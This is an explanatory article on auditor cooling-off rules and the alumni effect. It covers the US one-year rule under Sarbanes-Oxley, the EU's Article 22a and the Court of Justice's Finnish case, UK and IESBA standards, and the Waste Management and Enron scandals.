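# Cooling-off rules for auditors who join former clients, and the alumni effect

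## Why auditors join their clients and why this worries regulators

In auditing, a cooling-off period is the time that must pass between working on a company's audit and taking certain jobs at that company. Auditors often leave their firms to work for companies they have audited, where they help prepare accounts that their former colleagues then examine. The United States made a one-year wait compulsory for some of these moves in 2002, and the European Union and other jurisdictions have their own rules. The rules exist because regulators worry about the alumni effect, which is any change in an auditor's judgement or work because someone at the client used to work for the same audit firm. Researchers have tried to measure this effect and find out whether it is always harmful. Similar questions now arise about people who move between AI companies and the organizations that test their models.

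The term "cooling-off period" is also used for partner rotation, where partners who have led a client's audit for some years must hand it to a colleague for a while. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) calls that break a cooling-off period in its *Basis for Conclusions* (2017), for instance. A partner on such a break still works for the audit firm, whereas the cooling-off rules for job moves concern people who have left it for the client.

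### What an audit is for

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, which show what it earned over the year and what it owns and owes. They have reasons to make the figures look better, since their bonuses and share options may depend on them. An audit is a check of those statements by an outside accounting firm. The people at the firm who work on one client, called the engagement team, inspect records, watch stock counts, question the client's staff and ask outsiders to confirm balances. The firm then issues an audit opinion, its formal conclusion on whether the statements give a fair picture under the accounting rules. The opinion is called unqualified, or clean, if the firm concludes that they do.

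A company pays for its own audit, but the people who rely on it are mostly outsiders, such as shareholders, lenders and potential investors. An audit committee of board members appoints and oversees the auditor, while the engagement team works daily with the managers whose figures it is checking. An auditor who gives way to those managers is of little use to anyone else, so American securities law requires the auditors of public companies to be independent.

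The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, set out what independence means in its November 2000 rule, *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*. Independence in fact is an objective and unbiased state of mind. Auditors show it through professional skepticism, which means questioning what management says and testing it against evidence. Independence in appearance depends on whether a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgement. This is a narrower test than whether anybody at all might be suspicious. The ethics code of the English chartered accountants' institute, ICAEW (2017), makes the same distinction but calls the first kind independence of mind.

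The appearance of independence matters because nobody can see an auditor's state of mind. If investors doubt the auditor, they will trust the audit opinion less, however honest the work behind it. Hiring an auditor could therefore damage the appearance of independence without affecting the audit itself, so evidence about one is not evidence about the other. Surveys can measure appearance. Researchers mostly assess independence in fact by looking for signs in the accounts, such as restatements and abnormal accruals. A restatement is a company's correction of financial statements it has already published. Abnormal accruals are the part of reported profit that is neither cash flow nor explained by normal business, and they may be a sign that managers have been adjusting earnings.

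### Why companies hire their auditors

A company that hires someone from its audit engagement team gets a person who already knows its policies, controls and industry risks, gets on with its staff, and has had expensive training at the audit firm's cost, as Daugherty and Dickins (2008) point out in *The Value of 'Cooling Off'*. Such a person also brings experience of other clients' systems. For auditors, a senior finance job at a client is one of the main rewards of the career, and the prospect of one helps audit firms recruit.

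These moves are common. *The Auditor to Client Revolving Door and Earnings Management* (Geiger, North and O'Connell, 2002) recounts a 1978 survey by Eugene Imhoff of 258 audit professionals who had resigned from their firms within a year. Of these, 53 (about 20%) went to a client, and 42 of those 53 had worked on that client's audit. Daugherty and Dickins cite a 1999 study by Behn and colleagues, which found that about 33% of finance chiefs at Fortune 1,000 companies had worked at their company's current audit firm. That figure includes people who left the firm long before and people who never worked on the company's audit, so a rule aimed at recent members of the engagement team would cover only some of them.

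Shareholders may gain too. The SEC accepted that a former partner's expertise can improve a company's reporting, and that investors benefit when managers and directors can work effectively with the auditors. *When the client is a former auditor*, by Daoust and Malsch, draws on interviews with 36 former auditors then working in company accounting departments. One described sending the auditors an analysis of any new type of transaction before the quarter closed, so the company could correct a mistake before it reached the accounts. Others prepared files in the order they knew the auditors would want them, which saved time and fees.

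But a well-prepared file also influences the audit. The interviewees knew that auditors ask fewer questions about a tidy file. Daoust and Malsch argue that the interviewees were in effect betting that the auditors would do no more than their standard procedures required. Even the former auditors were often unsure where help stopped and influence began.

### How a move can weaken an audit

Deference is perhaps the most obvious danger. People who liked or respected a colleague may be slow to challenge that colleague's figures later, particularly if they used to report to him or her. One former auditor in Daoust and Malsch's study would send junior auditors back to their manager when their requests seemed foolish, and once the manager called to apologize. Another was audited by two people he had coached at the firm, and told them where they need not look. None of this has to involve bad faith.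 A waiting period helps to the extent that the old team breaks up in the meantime and the new team never worked with the person who left. It does less to reduce deference to a former senior partner, whose reputation may last in the firm for many years.

A former auditor also knows which balances the team tests, how large an error has to be before anyone pursues it, and what position the firm takes on a disputed accounting treatment. Someone who wanted to hide something would know where the team was unlikely to find it. "I had all the cards in my hands," one interviewee said of dealing with a former firm. Part of this knowledge goes out of date because the team can revise its plan each year, though the firm's general methods change more slowly. The team could also change the plan as soon as the person leaves, without the need for a cooling-off period.

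A partner who leaves to become a client's finance chief may also have capital in the audit firm and a pension due from it. If those payments vary with the firm's profits, the former partner has a personal stake in how well the firm does. If the pension is unfunded, the former partner also depends on the firm to pay it, and the SEC worried that this could give either side influence over the other. A cooling-off period doesn't solve this problem by itself, because the firm may still owe the money after a year. The firm can solve it by paying the money out, or by fixing the amount and setting the funds aside.

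The remaining danger comes before the move, when an auditor who hopes for a job at the client may go easy on the people who could offer it. Any waiting period begins after that audit is over, so it can only deter such leniency by making the job more distant and less certain and by giving the client a reason not to offer it. A client determined to reward a compliant auditor would have other means, such as a consulting contract once the auditor had resigned, as Geiger and colleagues note.

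A fixed wait should therefore help with deference and knowledge of the audit plan, have a weaker effect on job-seeking, and have no effect on the money. To judge how long the wait should be, one source is Imhoff, who asked accountants, bankers and financial analysts about a hypothetical auditor who took a post at a client. The accountants thought independence was safe if a supervisor had been away from the audit for more than six months, but the bankers and analysts still had doubts at up to 18 months. For junior staff, all three groups stopped worrying after about six months. These opinions about an imaginary case bear only on the appearance of independence, but they suggest that a single period for every rank will be too short for some people and too long for others.

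Later evidence also suggests that rank matters. *CPAs' employment with former audit clients and auditor independence* surveyed 205 auditors from the four largest firms and 196 from others after the Enron scandal. The auditors themselves saw independence as impaired when a partner or manager joined a former client.

### Safeguards instead of a wait

American accountants had argued about auditors joining clients for more than twenty years before Congress acted. In 1978 the Cohen Commission, set up by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), proposed barring audit firms from helping staff find jobs with clients. The AICPA eventually settled for an ethics ruling that auditors discussing a job with a client must stop working on its audit. In 1993 it went further and suggested that the SEC bar partners from joining a client for one year after working on its audit. The SEC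 replied that such a rule would be very hard to implement and enforce.

The question passed to the Independence Standards Board (ISB), a private body that set independence standards for the auditors of American public companies from 1997 to 2001. It had four accountants and four members of the public, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The board acknowledged in a March 1999 discussion paper that a mandatory cooling-off period might make auditors look more independent, according to the SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* (2003). It still decided against requiring one.

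The board's Standard No. 3, issued in July 2000, instead treated a firm's independence as impaired if a former employee at the client could damage the audit through knowledge of the firm and relationships with its people, unless the firm had taken steps that effectively removed the risk. Auditors had to report job talks with the client, and the firm then took them off the audit and reviewed their recent work for signs of leniency. After the move, the firm had to consider changing the audit plan and make sure the remaining team had the standing to deal with its former colleague. The firm and the former employee had to settle what they owed each other. If the former employee joined the client within a year of leaving the firm and had significant contact with the audit team, an auditor from elsewhere in the firm had to review the next annual audit separately.

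Geiger and colleagues list the board's reasons for rejecting a fixed period. The board thought it would be hard to enforce, and hard to draft because the rule would have to specify which ranks and kinds of staff it covered. Companies benefited from being able to hire from the audit team. Audit firms were already struggling to attract good people, and blocking a popular career move would make recruiting harder. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *ISB Issues Employment Standard* (2000), the board also feared that limits on hiring would hurt smaller companies most, because they are less well known to recruits. One managing partner in Denver told the journal that his firm did not lose that many people to audit clients.

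In November 2000 the SEC also declined to impose a waiting period, saying it "unnecessarily restricts the employment opportunities of former professionals". But it had little faith in the ISB's alternative, because such safeguards leave each firm to judge the extent of its own self-interest, and in the SEC's experience firms with these controls had still broken basic independence rules. It preferred a few strict conditions. A former partner could take a job with influence over a client's accounts only if he or she had no say in the audit firm's affairs, no capital left in it, and no payments due from it except fixed sums that the firm had fully funded. These conditions cut the financial tie but did not address the risks of deference and inside knowledge, both of which the SEC had described in the same document.

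The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which now regulates American auditors, still follows the ISB's approach. It treats a firm as no longer independent when someone who leaves the firm takes a key position at a client, unless the firm meets a list of conditions. The first condition in the PCAOB's *Employment or association with attest clients* concerns the money still due to that person.

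### Waste Management and Enron

Two scandals changed the politics, the first of them at Waste Management, a rubbish-collection and landfill company. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, had audited the company since before it went public in 1971. In 1998 Waste Management admitted that it had overstated its pre-tax earnings by $1.43 billion, then the largest restatement in the SEC's history. Andersen had given the original accounts clean opinions. In June 2001 the firm agreed to pay $7 million, without admitting or denying wrongdoing. CNNfn's *Andersen wrong on audits* (2001) reported the SEC's complaint that Andersen and its partners "failed to stand up to company management". The following March the SEC (2002) sued the company's founder and five other former top officers, and put investors' losses at more than $6 billion.

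According to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Arthur Andersen LLP* (2001), until 1997 every chief financial officer and chief accounting officer in Waste Management's history as a public company had previously been an auditor at Andersen. About 14 former Andersen employees worked at the company during the 1990s, most often in key finance posts.

In the 1993 audit of Waste Management, Andersen's engagement team found misstatements of $128 million, enough to cut that year's profit before special items by 12%. The team asked the company to correct them, but it refused. Senior Andersen partners decided to issue a clean opinion anyway, and the firm negotiated a plan for the company to write off the errors, typically over five to seven years. The two finance officers who signed the plan for Waste Management were Andersen alumni.

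That looks like deference, but fees could also explain it. Waste Management had capped Andersen's audit fees and let the firm earn more from other work. Between 1991 and 1997, Andersen billed the company's headquarters about $7.5 million for audits and $11.8 million for other services, and a sister firm billed about $6 million more for consulting. Andersen took these billings into account when it set the lead partner's pay. An audit firm with no alumni at the client might have given way for the fees alone, so the influence of the alumni cannot be separated from that of the fees in this case.

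Richard Causey, chief accounting officer of Enron, the Houston energy trader that collapsed in late 2001, had been a senior manager at Andersen and had worked on the Enron account. In February 2002 a special committee of Enron's board reported that he had taken part in accounting judgements that "went well beyond the aggressive", and that Andersen had agreed to most if not all of them. Geiger and colleagues cite other examples, including the telecoms firm Global Crossing, whose vice president for finance had been the Andersen partner in charge of its audit, and the Australian insurer HIH.

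Such a list is weak evidence of an alumni effect. If about a third of finance chiefs at large companies had links to their current auditor, a fair number of scandals would involve such a person even if the links did no harm. Learning more requires comparing companies that hired their auditors with similar companies that did not.

Senators Christopher Dodd and Jon Corzine proposed to stop an audit firm from auditing any company whose controller or finance chief had worked for the firm in the previous two years. Martin Lipton, a prominent corporate lawyer, was advising clients to wait three years before hiring key members of the audit team. In July 2002 Congress chose a one-year period in section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and applied it only to people who had worked on the company's own audit.

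Such a rule would have had very little effect on the Waste Management audits that the SEC condemned. The finance chief had left Andersen in 1973, and all but a few of the other alumni there had left more than ten years before the 1993 audit began. Even the chief accounting officer, who had run the Andersen division responsible for the audit, had been at the company for about three years by then.

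## The one-year rule in the United States

Section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars an accounting firm from auditing a public company if the company's chief executive, controller, chief financial officer or chief accounting officer, or anyone in an equivalent post, worked for the firm and "participated in any capacity" in the company's audit during the year before the current audit began. The section is only one sentence long, and it left open which posts are equivalent, when an audit begins, and whether a day of helping out counts as participation.

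The SEC settled these points in a rule it adopted in January 2003, after hearing from audit firms, companies and investor groups. The rule applies to people who started at a client on or after 6 May 2003. The SEC thought it unfair to make people who already had such jobs give them up.

### Who has to wait

The waiting period applies to members of the engagement team. The SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, which contains the current rule, defines that team broadly to include every partner and professional employee who takes part in the audit, as well as colleagues the team consults on technical or industry questions. The lead partner, who has primary responsibility for the audit, and the concurring partner, who reviews the team's main judgements (and is called the engagement quality reviewer in the current rule), always count as members. Everyone else counts only if they put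 in more than ten hours during the annual audit period.

The SEC's original proposal had no ten-hour threshold. KPMG, the AICPA and the Scottish chartered accountants' institute objected that some people on the team play no meaningful part in the audit, and the SEC agreed. Its example was a staff member who spends one day watching a stock count and probably has little contact with the rest of the team or with the client's managers. The SEC took the ten-hour figure from its existing independence rules.

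Some smaller firms and their associations wanted the rule to cover partners only. The SEC refused because Congress had clearly meant the waiting period to apply more widely. A junior auditor who spent eleven hours on the client must wait as long as the partner who led the audit, although the people in Imhoff's survey stopped worrying about junior staff after about six months. The rule probably does little harm to juniors, since few of them are in line for the jobs it restricts.

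### Which jobs and which employers count

The Act covers four officers, but the SEC used a wider category, the financial reporting oversight role, which is any job whose holder can influence the contents of the financial statements or the people who prepare them. The SEC's examples are directors, the chief executive, the president, the chief financial, operating and accounting officers, the general counsel, the controller, the treasurer, and the heads of internal audit and financial reporting.

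Eli Lilly, PricewaterhouseCoopers and others asked the SEC to limit the rule to the four named posts, while the Consumer Federation of America supported the wider test. The SEC replied that companies do not use uniform titles, that controllers at different companies have different duties, and that Congress itself had included equivalent positions. It also wanted to cover directors, who may have a lot of contact with the audit team. A director is hard to describe as equivalent to a controller or finance chief, so the SEC seems to have gone further than Congress here.

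A former team member may still go straight to a client in a post that is too junior to influence the accounts or has nothing to do with them. The rule counts back from the year the company first employed the person, so taking a junior post and then being promoted quickly is not an obvious way round it.

The SEC first proposed to cover jobs at any "audit client", including affiliates such as the company's parent and some sister companies. KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers said that firms would struggle to keep track of hiring across such a group, and the SEC limited the rule to the issuer, meaning the company whose securities the public can buy. A job at a subsidiary can still count, according to the SEC's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* (2017), a set of staff answers that do not have the force of rules, because an issuer's consolidated accounts combine its subsidiaries'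 figures with its own. The staff would consider how far the person is involved in the issuer's financial reporting and how much the job affects the consolidated accounts. The finance chief of a large division would probably have to wait, but one at a very small subsidiary might not.

Besides the ten-hour threshold, the rule has two exceptions, one of which covers mergers. Suppose an auditor who worked on company X's audit becomes finance chief of company Y, which her old firm does not audit. X then buys Y and gives her an oversight role in the combined business. The firm can keep auditing X if she did not take the job in anticipation of the merger and X's audit committee knows about her previous work at the firm. Since 2021, a more general provision has also protected audit firms when a client's merger causes them to breach the independence rules, provided that they complied before the merger,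 had controls to spot such problems and dealt with the breach promptly.

The other exception is for emergencies and unusual situations. Deloitte and the European Commission had warned that in some countries the rule might be extremely difficult or costly to follow. For the exception to apply, the client's audit committee must decide that the hire is in investors' interests. The SEC expected companies to use it "very rarely".

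Investment funds needed their own version of the rule because outside companies usually run a fund and prepare its accounts. A rule limited to jobs at the fund itself would miss most of the people who do this work. The SEC proposed to cover oversight roles at every company in the fund's group, but fund managers and auditors objected that this would block jobs unconnected with any fund. The final rule covers only jobs related to a fund's operations and financial reporting. But it also applies across funds in the same group, so someone who audited one fund may not go straight to a job overseeing the accounts of another if the same firm audits both.

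### How long "one year" is

The Act's one-year period runs back from the start of an audit, but audits have no obvious starting date. Ernst & Young, KPMG and the Californian public pension fund CalPERS were among those who said the proposed period would be hard to work out, since each member of the audit team might have a different date. The SEC responded by setting a uniform date. Under the rule, the audit of a year's accounts begins the day after the company files its annual report for the previous year and ends the day it files the next one.

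The SEC illustrated the rule with an imaginary company, Issuer A, which files its annual reports on 15 March 2003, 5 April 2004 and 10 March 2005. The 2003 audit runs from 16 March 2003 to 5 April 2004, and the 2004 audit from 6 April 2004 to 10 March 2005. Someone who worked on the 2003 audit cannot take an oversight role at Issuer A until the audit firm has finished the 2004 audit, so the earliest starting date is 11 March 2005.

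| Last day of work on the audit | Earliest start at Issuer A | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March 2003 | 11 March 2005 | 718 days |
| 5 April 2004 | 11 March 2005 | 340 days |
| 6 April 2004 | 31 March 2006 | 724 days |

Someone who stopped work on 24 March 2003, a few days into the 2003 audit, has to wait almost two years, while someone who stayed until the last day of that audit has to wait about eleven months. A lead partner who worked one more day, on 6 April 2004, would have taken part in the 2004 audit and so would have to wait more than a year longer. The longer wait would apply to an ordinary team member only if they worked more than ten hours in the new period.

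"One year" therefore means that the firm must complete a full annual audit after the last one on which the person worked. If a company files on the same date every year, the wait is between one and two years. It is less than a year only when the company files earlier the second time, as Issuer A did in 2005. That result fits the wording of the law badly, because 5 April 2004 is less than a year before 11 March 2005, when the next audit began, but the SEC said it measures the period by filing dates.

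Measuring the wait in audits makes some sense given the dangers the rule is meant to address. By the time the former colleague joins the client, the audit team has planned and completed an audit without that person on either side, so anything the person knows about the audit plan is at least one cycle old. The rule also gives auditors who want to leave a reason to finish the current audit first. At its longest, the American wait is close to the two years that the European Union requires of the most senior auditors.

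The period runs from the person's last work on the audit, not from the day he or she leaves the firm. A partner can move to other clients, stay at the firm for another year or two, and then go directly to the old client. This makes the rule much easier on auditors, who need not spend the period unemployed or in a job they do not want. But because someone can work at the audit firm on Friday and become the client's finance chief on Monday, the rule does little to stop the client's auditors from deferring to a former colleague.

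### What happens if a company hires too soon

Section 206 forbids an accounting firm to audit a company that hires a member of the engagement team too soon. It does not forbid the auditor to take the job or the company to offer it. After such a hire, the firm is no longer independent, and the U.S. Code bars it from issuing an audit report on that company. A firm that continues the audit anyway also violates the Securities Exchange Act, under a separate rule that the SEC adopted at the same time.

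Under this rule, an audit firm can lose a client because of a decision made by the client and a former employee of the firm. The firm therefore has good reason to warn departing staff, record who worked on which audit, and get clients to check before they hire.

The client has reasons to cooperate. It must file audited accounts every year, so if it loses its auditor, it has to find another quickly. It also has to announce the change to investors within four business days, as Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure* explains. NextEra Energy, an American power company, describes its own checks on a web page explaining the rules, *Auditor Independence*. The company checks whether each job candidate may have worked on its audit, whether the job is a financial reporting oversight role, and whether the candidate would keep financial ties to the accounting firm. It gives its contract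 with that firm as one reason for the checks, so at least one audit firm seems to have made its client share the work of following the rule.

Section 206 prohibits the combination of hiring from the audit team and keeping the same audit firm, but it does not penalise the person who moves. Few companies will want to replace their auditor for the sake of one recruit, though some will, particularly if they were planning to change firms anyway. The new finance chief's former colleagues then no longer audit the company, so the alumni effect cannot arise. The rule deals better with problems after the move than with favours before it, since a client willing to change audit firms can still give a job at once to someone who audited it leniently.

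### Companies about to list

A private company need not follow the SEC's cooling-off rule, but when it lists its shares it has to file audited accounts for earlier years. The SEC's staff said in 2003 that the rule then applied to every year covered by the audit report, typically three. The staff counted from the day after the auditor released its report, because there were no earlier annual reports on file with the SEC. A young company might have lawfully hired the manager of its audit as finance chief, then learned when it wanted to list that its auditor did not count as independent.

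For foreign companies, the SEC applied its independence rules only from the start of the last fiscal year before the first filing, provided that the auditor had met the home country's independence standards before that. The SEC's *Qualifications of Accountants* (2020) extended this shorter period to American companies from June 2021, again provided that the auditor had met whatever standards applied in the earlier years.

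Audit firms and private equity investors had told the SEC that the longer period could delay a listing and add to its cost. The New York State Society of CPAs answered that companies think about going public for years and so have time to prepare. The Consumer Federation of America pointed to serious questions about the accounting at some of the largest private companies. The SEC was not persuaded that a shorter period would make financial reporting worse.

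The SEC's employment rules apply only during the period that this amendment shortened, so the staff's three-year answer from 2003 appears to be out of date. Earlier hires may still matter, because a finance chief who arrived three years before the listing may well be in office during the last year before it, and because the SEC still considers older relationships under its general test of whether a reasonable investor would think the auditor impartial.

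### Rules that apply without a waiting period

Alongside the waiting period, the SEC kept its 2000 rule against former auditors who still have a financial stake in the audit firm or influence over it. This rule is broader than the waiting period because it has no time limit, covers people who never worked on the client's audit, and applies to private audit clients whose auditors must meet SEC standards. It also covers what the SEC calls accounting roles, in which a person has more than minimal influence over the accounting records. If someone was never a partner and left the firm more than five years ago, a fixed pension from the firm does not have to be fully funded if the amount is immaterial to them.

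The PCAOB's rule, ET 101-2, keeps the Independence Standards Board's checks on the audit plan and the remaining team. It applies no matter how long ago the person left the firm, so in principle it would have covered the Andersen alumni at Waste Management. Any money the firm owes the former colleague must not be material to the firm, and a fixed formula must determine the payments. The former colleague may not advise the firm, have an office there or appear in its staff directory.

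The PCAOB also kept the board's requirement for a separate review of the next audit when the person joins the client within a year. Unlike the SEC's period, this year starts when the person leaves the firm. A partner who spent a year on other clients and then went directly to the old one would satisfy the SEC's rule, but the firm would still have to do the review. These safeguards are also less rigid than the SEC's rule because a firm that omits the review or another check keeps its independence if the lapse was isolated and inadvertent and the firm promptly corrects it.

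A new version of ET 101-2 takes effect on 15 December 2026, a year later than the PCAOB originally planned, as part of wider changes to its quality control and ethics standards. In the passage on auditors who are discussing a job with a client, the new version refers to EI 1000, a new standard on integrity and objectivity, instead of ET 102. The duty to report job talks and step off the audit is unchanged.

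People also move from the client to the audit firm. The SEC sets no fixed wait for them, but they may not take part in, or be able to influence, the audit of any period during which they worked for the client. If an accountant leaves a company in June 2026 and its financial year is the calendar year, she must have nothing to do with the audit of its 2026 accounts, but she could join the team for 2027. The rule prevents people from auditing their own work, but still allows them to audit their former boss's work soon after they leave.

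### Enforcement

Cases about the cooling-off rule appear to be rare. The closest thing to regular data comes from the PCAOB's inspections of audit firms, in which inspectors write a comment form when they think they have found a deficiency. According to the PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Independence* (2024), business and employment relationships featured in 5% of the forms about independence in 2021, 9% in 2022 and 3% in 2023. These shares include business deals between firms and clients as well as jobs. The PCAOB's staff described audit firms that employed someone who was also working for a client, and auditors who looked for a job at a client without telling their firm and so stayed on the audit. The staff gave no example of a former auditor who had joined a client too soon.

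Enforcement actions show a similar pattern. King & Spalding's *The SEC's New SOX Group* (2026), a law firm's analysis of auditor enforcement, counts 50 standalone SEC actions against auditors since the start of 2021 and nearly four times as many by the PCAOB. Two of the cases it describes involved auditors who were not independent, but it identifies neither as a breach of the waiting period.

Perhaps companies and audit firms comply, since the rule is fairly clear, the firm can lose a client over a breach, and checks like NextEra's are easy to carry out. Or some breaches may go unnoticed. A finance chief's public biography can show that he or she came from the company's auditor, but only the firm's time records show whether that person spent nine hours on the audit or ninety. Which explanation is right cannot be determined from the inspection figures.

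The basic one-year requirement has not changed since the SEC adopted it in 2003, but enforcement against auditors in general has fallen sharply. The SEC began 10 accounting and auditing actions in 2025, down from 31 in 2024 and the fewest in nine years, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC, PCAOB audit enforcement hits multiyear lows during leadership shakeups*. At the end of March 2026, the PCAOB had announced no enforcement cases since its new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, took office, while the SEC was recruiting for a new group to investigate audit firms and breaches of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The law firm King & Spalding expects more investigations as a result, but mostly of fraud and egregious misconduct. The new group is therefore unlikely to give priority to a company that hires one of its auditors a few weeks too early.

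## The rules in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the international code

The European Union places the waiting period on the auditor who moves, not on the audit firm. The rule is Article 22a of the Audit Directive, which sets common standards for statutory audits (audits required by law). Because directives do not bind individuals directly, each member state must write the rule into its own law and may make it stricter.

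### Article 22a

Article 22a is strictest for key audit partners, the auditors who have primary responsibility for an audit or sign its report. In the audit of a group of companies, the term also includes the auditors in charge at important subsidiaries. After giving up the role, a key audit partner must wait at least one year before taking a key management position at the audited company, joining its audit committee, or becoming a non-executive or supervisory director. The minimum is two years for public-interest entities, which include listed companies, banks and insurers.

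Other partners and employees who worked directly on the audit must wait at least one year before taking any of these jobs, even at a public-interest entity, but only if they are personally licensed to carry out statutory audits.

If a key audit partner, a licensed manager and an unlicensed trainee all finish work on a bank's audit in March 2026, the partner can become the bank's finance chief in March 2028, the manager in March 2027 and the trainee, in theory, immediately. These waiting periods fit the opinions in Imhoff's survey better than the American rule does, because people in the survey worried for longer about senior auditors than about junior ones. The rule's weak point is that a senior specialist without an auditor's licence, such as a tax partner who advised the audit team, does not have to wait under Article 22a. The SEC would count the same person as a member of the team after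 more than ten hours' work.

The article does not define a key management position. A treasurer or head of internal audit has an oversight role under the SEC's rule, but whether either job counts as a key management position in the EU may depend on the company and national law. The article mentions only jobs at the audited company, not at its parent or subsidiaries, and it makes no exception for mergers or emergencies. It covers a much wider range of companies than the American rule, because it applies to every company that must have a statutory audit, including private ones.

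As in the United States, the cooling-off period starts when the person stops working on the audit, so a partner can spend it working for the firm's other clients. Many partners will have to change clients anyway, because EU law requires key audit partners to stop auditing a public-interest client after at most seven years.

The EU had a narrower rule before 2014. Article 42(3) of the 2006 Directive made key audit partners wait two years before taking a key management position at a public-interest entity. It did not cover seats on the board or audit committee, other members of the audit team, or companies outside the public-interest category. The 2014 amendment filled these gaps without changing the two-year wait. Campos Sánchez-Bordona (2020), in *Opinion of Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona delivered on 10 December 2020*, dates the ban on later jobs to 2014, but the 2006 Directive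 already imposed one on key audit partners at public-interest entities.

In the preamble to the amending law, *Directive 2014/56/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), lawmakers called for "an appropriate period" before auditors take managerial or board posts, but gave no reason for choosing one year or two. They have since amended other parts of the Audit Directive, for instance to cover sustainability reporting. Article 22a had not changed since the 2014 amendment in the version of 18 March 2026 published by EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database.

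### Case C-950/19

In March 2021 the EU's Court of Justice decided what it means to "take up" a job under Article 22a. The judgment, *Urteil des Gerichtshofs (Fünfte Kammer)* (2021), concerned a Finnish auditor identified only as A. A had been the key audit partner for a listed company since 2014, and he finished the audit of its 2017 accounts on 5 February 2018. On 12 July he signed a contract to become its finance director and a board member, and he stopped acting as its auditor the same day. He had presumably discussed the job while he was still in charge of the audit.

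The company announced the appointment to the stock exchange five days later and said that A would start in February 2019. He left the audit firm on 31 August. That day the company assured the audit regulator in writing that he would hold no key management or finance post until the audit report on its 2018 accounts was out.

On 13 November 2018 the regulator fined A €50,000, the most Finnish law allowed, for ignoring the two-year wait. A month later a different audit firm took over the company's audit. The new firm finished work on the 2018 accounts on 5 February 2019, and A then started his new job.

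A admitted that he had broken the rule. Even on his own reading, he had waited only about seven months after giving up the role, and he asked the administrative court in Helsinki only to cut the fine by at least half. The date the breach began mattered because Finnish law based the size of the fine partly on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The regulator thought it began when A signed the contract. A argued that nobody takes up a job before starting work in it. Until then, he said, a person may feel attached to the new employer but has no position there and cannot influence its accounts, and the plan may still fall through.

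He also pointed out that the company had changed audit firms, so he had never worked there while his old firm was auditing it. In his view, a full year had in substance passed between the end of his last audit, in February 2018, and the day he started. He thought the fine should apply only where the old firm continues to audit the company after the hire.

The regulator conceded that the wording could be read either way, and that it would be wrong to punish something that had not yet happened. But it argued that a signed contract, particularly one announced to the markets, already changes how people behave, and that the auditor owes the new employer some loyalty from the day it is signed.

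The Helsinki court asked the Court of Justice which reading was right. The Directive is equally valid in every official language, but the versions differ. The German and French verbs suggest that the person must be doing the job or about to do it, while the Spanish and Italian ones suggest that accepting it is enough. Because the wording did not settle the question, the judges looked at the purpose of the rule.

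They held that independence has an internal and an external side, which correspond roughly to independence in fact and in appearance. In its English summary of the case, the Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that a contract between an auditor and an audited company can create a conflict of interest or the appearance of one. Outsiders may then wonder whether the prospect of the job influenced audits that the person had already completed. In the full judgment, the Court added that the ban is meant to keep auditors from being tempted to write a favourable report in the hope of being rewarded with a senior post.

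On 24 March 2021 the Court ruled that an auditor takes up a management position on signing the employment contract, even if the work has not yet begun. On that reading, A had not waited at all before taking up the position. The Court left the Helsinki court to decide what this meant for the fine.

The judges did not find that A's audits were poor, and they did not need to, because their reasoning rests largely on how the contract would look to outsiders. The American rule is meant to protect audits done after the person has moved. A's old firm did no such audit, so his move would probably have been acceptable under the SEC's waiting period. The Court's reasoning shows that the European rule also protects the audits A had led before he left, and a change of audit firm does not protect those.

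The ruling prevents auditors from avoiding the cooling-off period by signing a contract at once and setting the starting date two years ahead. It is less clear how the rules apply before anyone signs, because the Court thought that even opening negotiations could create a conflict of interest, but its formal answer covers only the contract. An auditor and a company could reach an informal understanding and wait two years to sign, which a regulator would find much harder to prove.

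### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the European waiting periods in its own legislation when it left the EU, and added duties for the audit firm. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, sets out these duties in its Ethical Standard. The consultation draft of the current version, the FRC's *Ethical Standard 2023* (2023), repeats the legal rule that a key audit partner must wait two years before joining a former client that is a public-interest entity, and one year before joining any other former client. The rule covers key management positions, seats on the audit committee and any other directorship.

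Under the strictest rule for firms, a firm must resign as auditor if an engagement partner, the partner who leads the audit, becomes a director or key manager at the client within two years of leading the audit. The partner can also face a penalty. The standard has a separate exemption for small companies, where a forced change of auditor might be out of proportion to the risk.

Other duties apply when any former partner joins a client, even if the partner never worked on its audit. Before doing any more work for that client, the firm must make sure that it has no significant remaining connection with the former partner. Otherwise, it must withdraw. The firm must settle what it owes the person, including retirement benefits, unless the payments follow arrangements fixed in advance that neither side can influence. The former partner may not take part, or seem to take part, in the firm's business.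 These duties have no time limit, and neither does the SEC's rule on money that a firm owes its former partners.

When someone else from the audit team moves, the firm has to judge how serious the threat is. It considers the person's old and new positions, how much contact the person will have with the team, and how long ago the person left. These are sensible questions because they allow for differences between cases, which a fixed period does not. But they leave the firm to judge its own independence, which was the SEC's objection to the Independence Standards Board's approach in 2000.

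The final standard took effect on 15 December 2024. The FRC's (2024) announcement described only one new restriction, which concerned fees from groups of clients under common control, not auditors changing jobs. The FRC's *Consultations* list shows no consultation on the Ethical Standard between October 2025 and early November 2026.

### The international code

IESBA's code of ethics applies where a country, a professional body or an audit firm adopts it. Section 524 deals with auditors who join clients. As in the United States, the audit firm stops being independent if someone covered by the restrictions joins the client too soon.

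The restricted jobs are director, officer and any other post with significant influence over the client's accounting records or financial statements. If a former key audit partner takes one of these jobs at a public-interest entity, the firm stays independent only if the client has issued audited accounts since the partner gave up the audit role. Those accounts must cover at least twelve months, and the partner must not have been on the team that audited them.

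If a company publishes its accounts for each calendar year in the following March, a partner who completes the audit of the 2025 accounts in March 2026, and does no more work for the company, can join it when the 2026 accounts are published in March 2027. If the partner stays until June 2026 and helps to plan the audit of the 2026 accounts, those accounts do not count and the wait lasts until March 2028. The result is much like the SEC's rule. Because the accounts must cover twelve months, a company cannot shorten the wait by changing its year-end and publishing accounts that cover only a few months.

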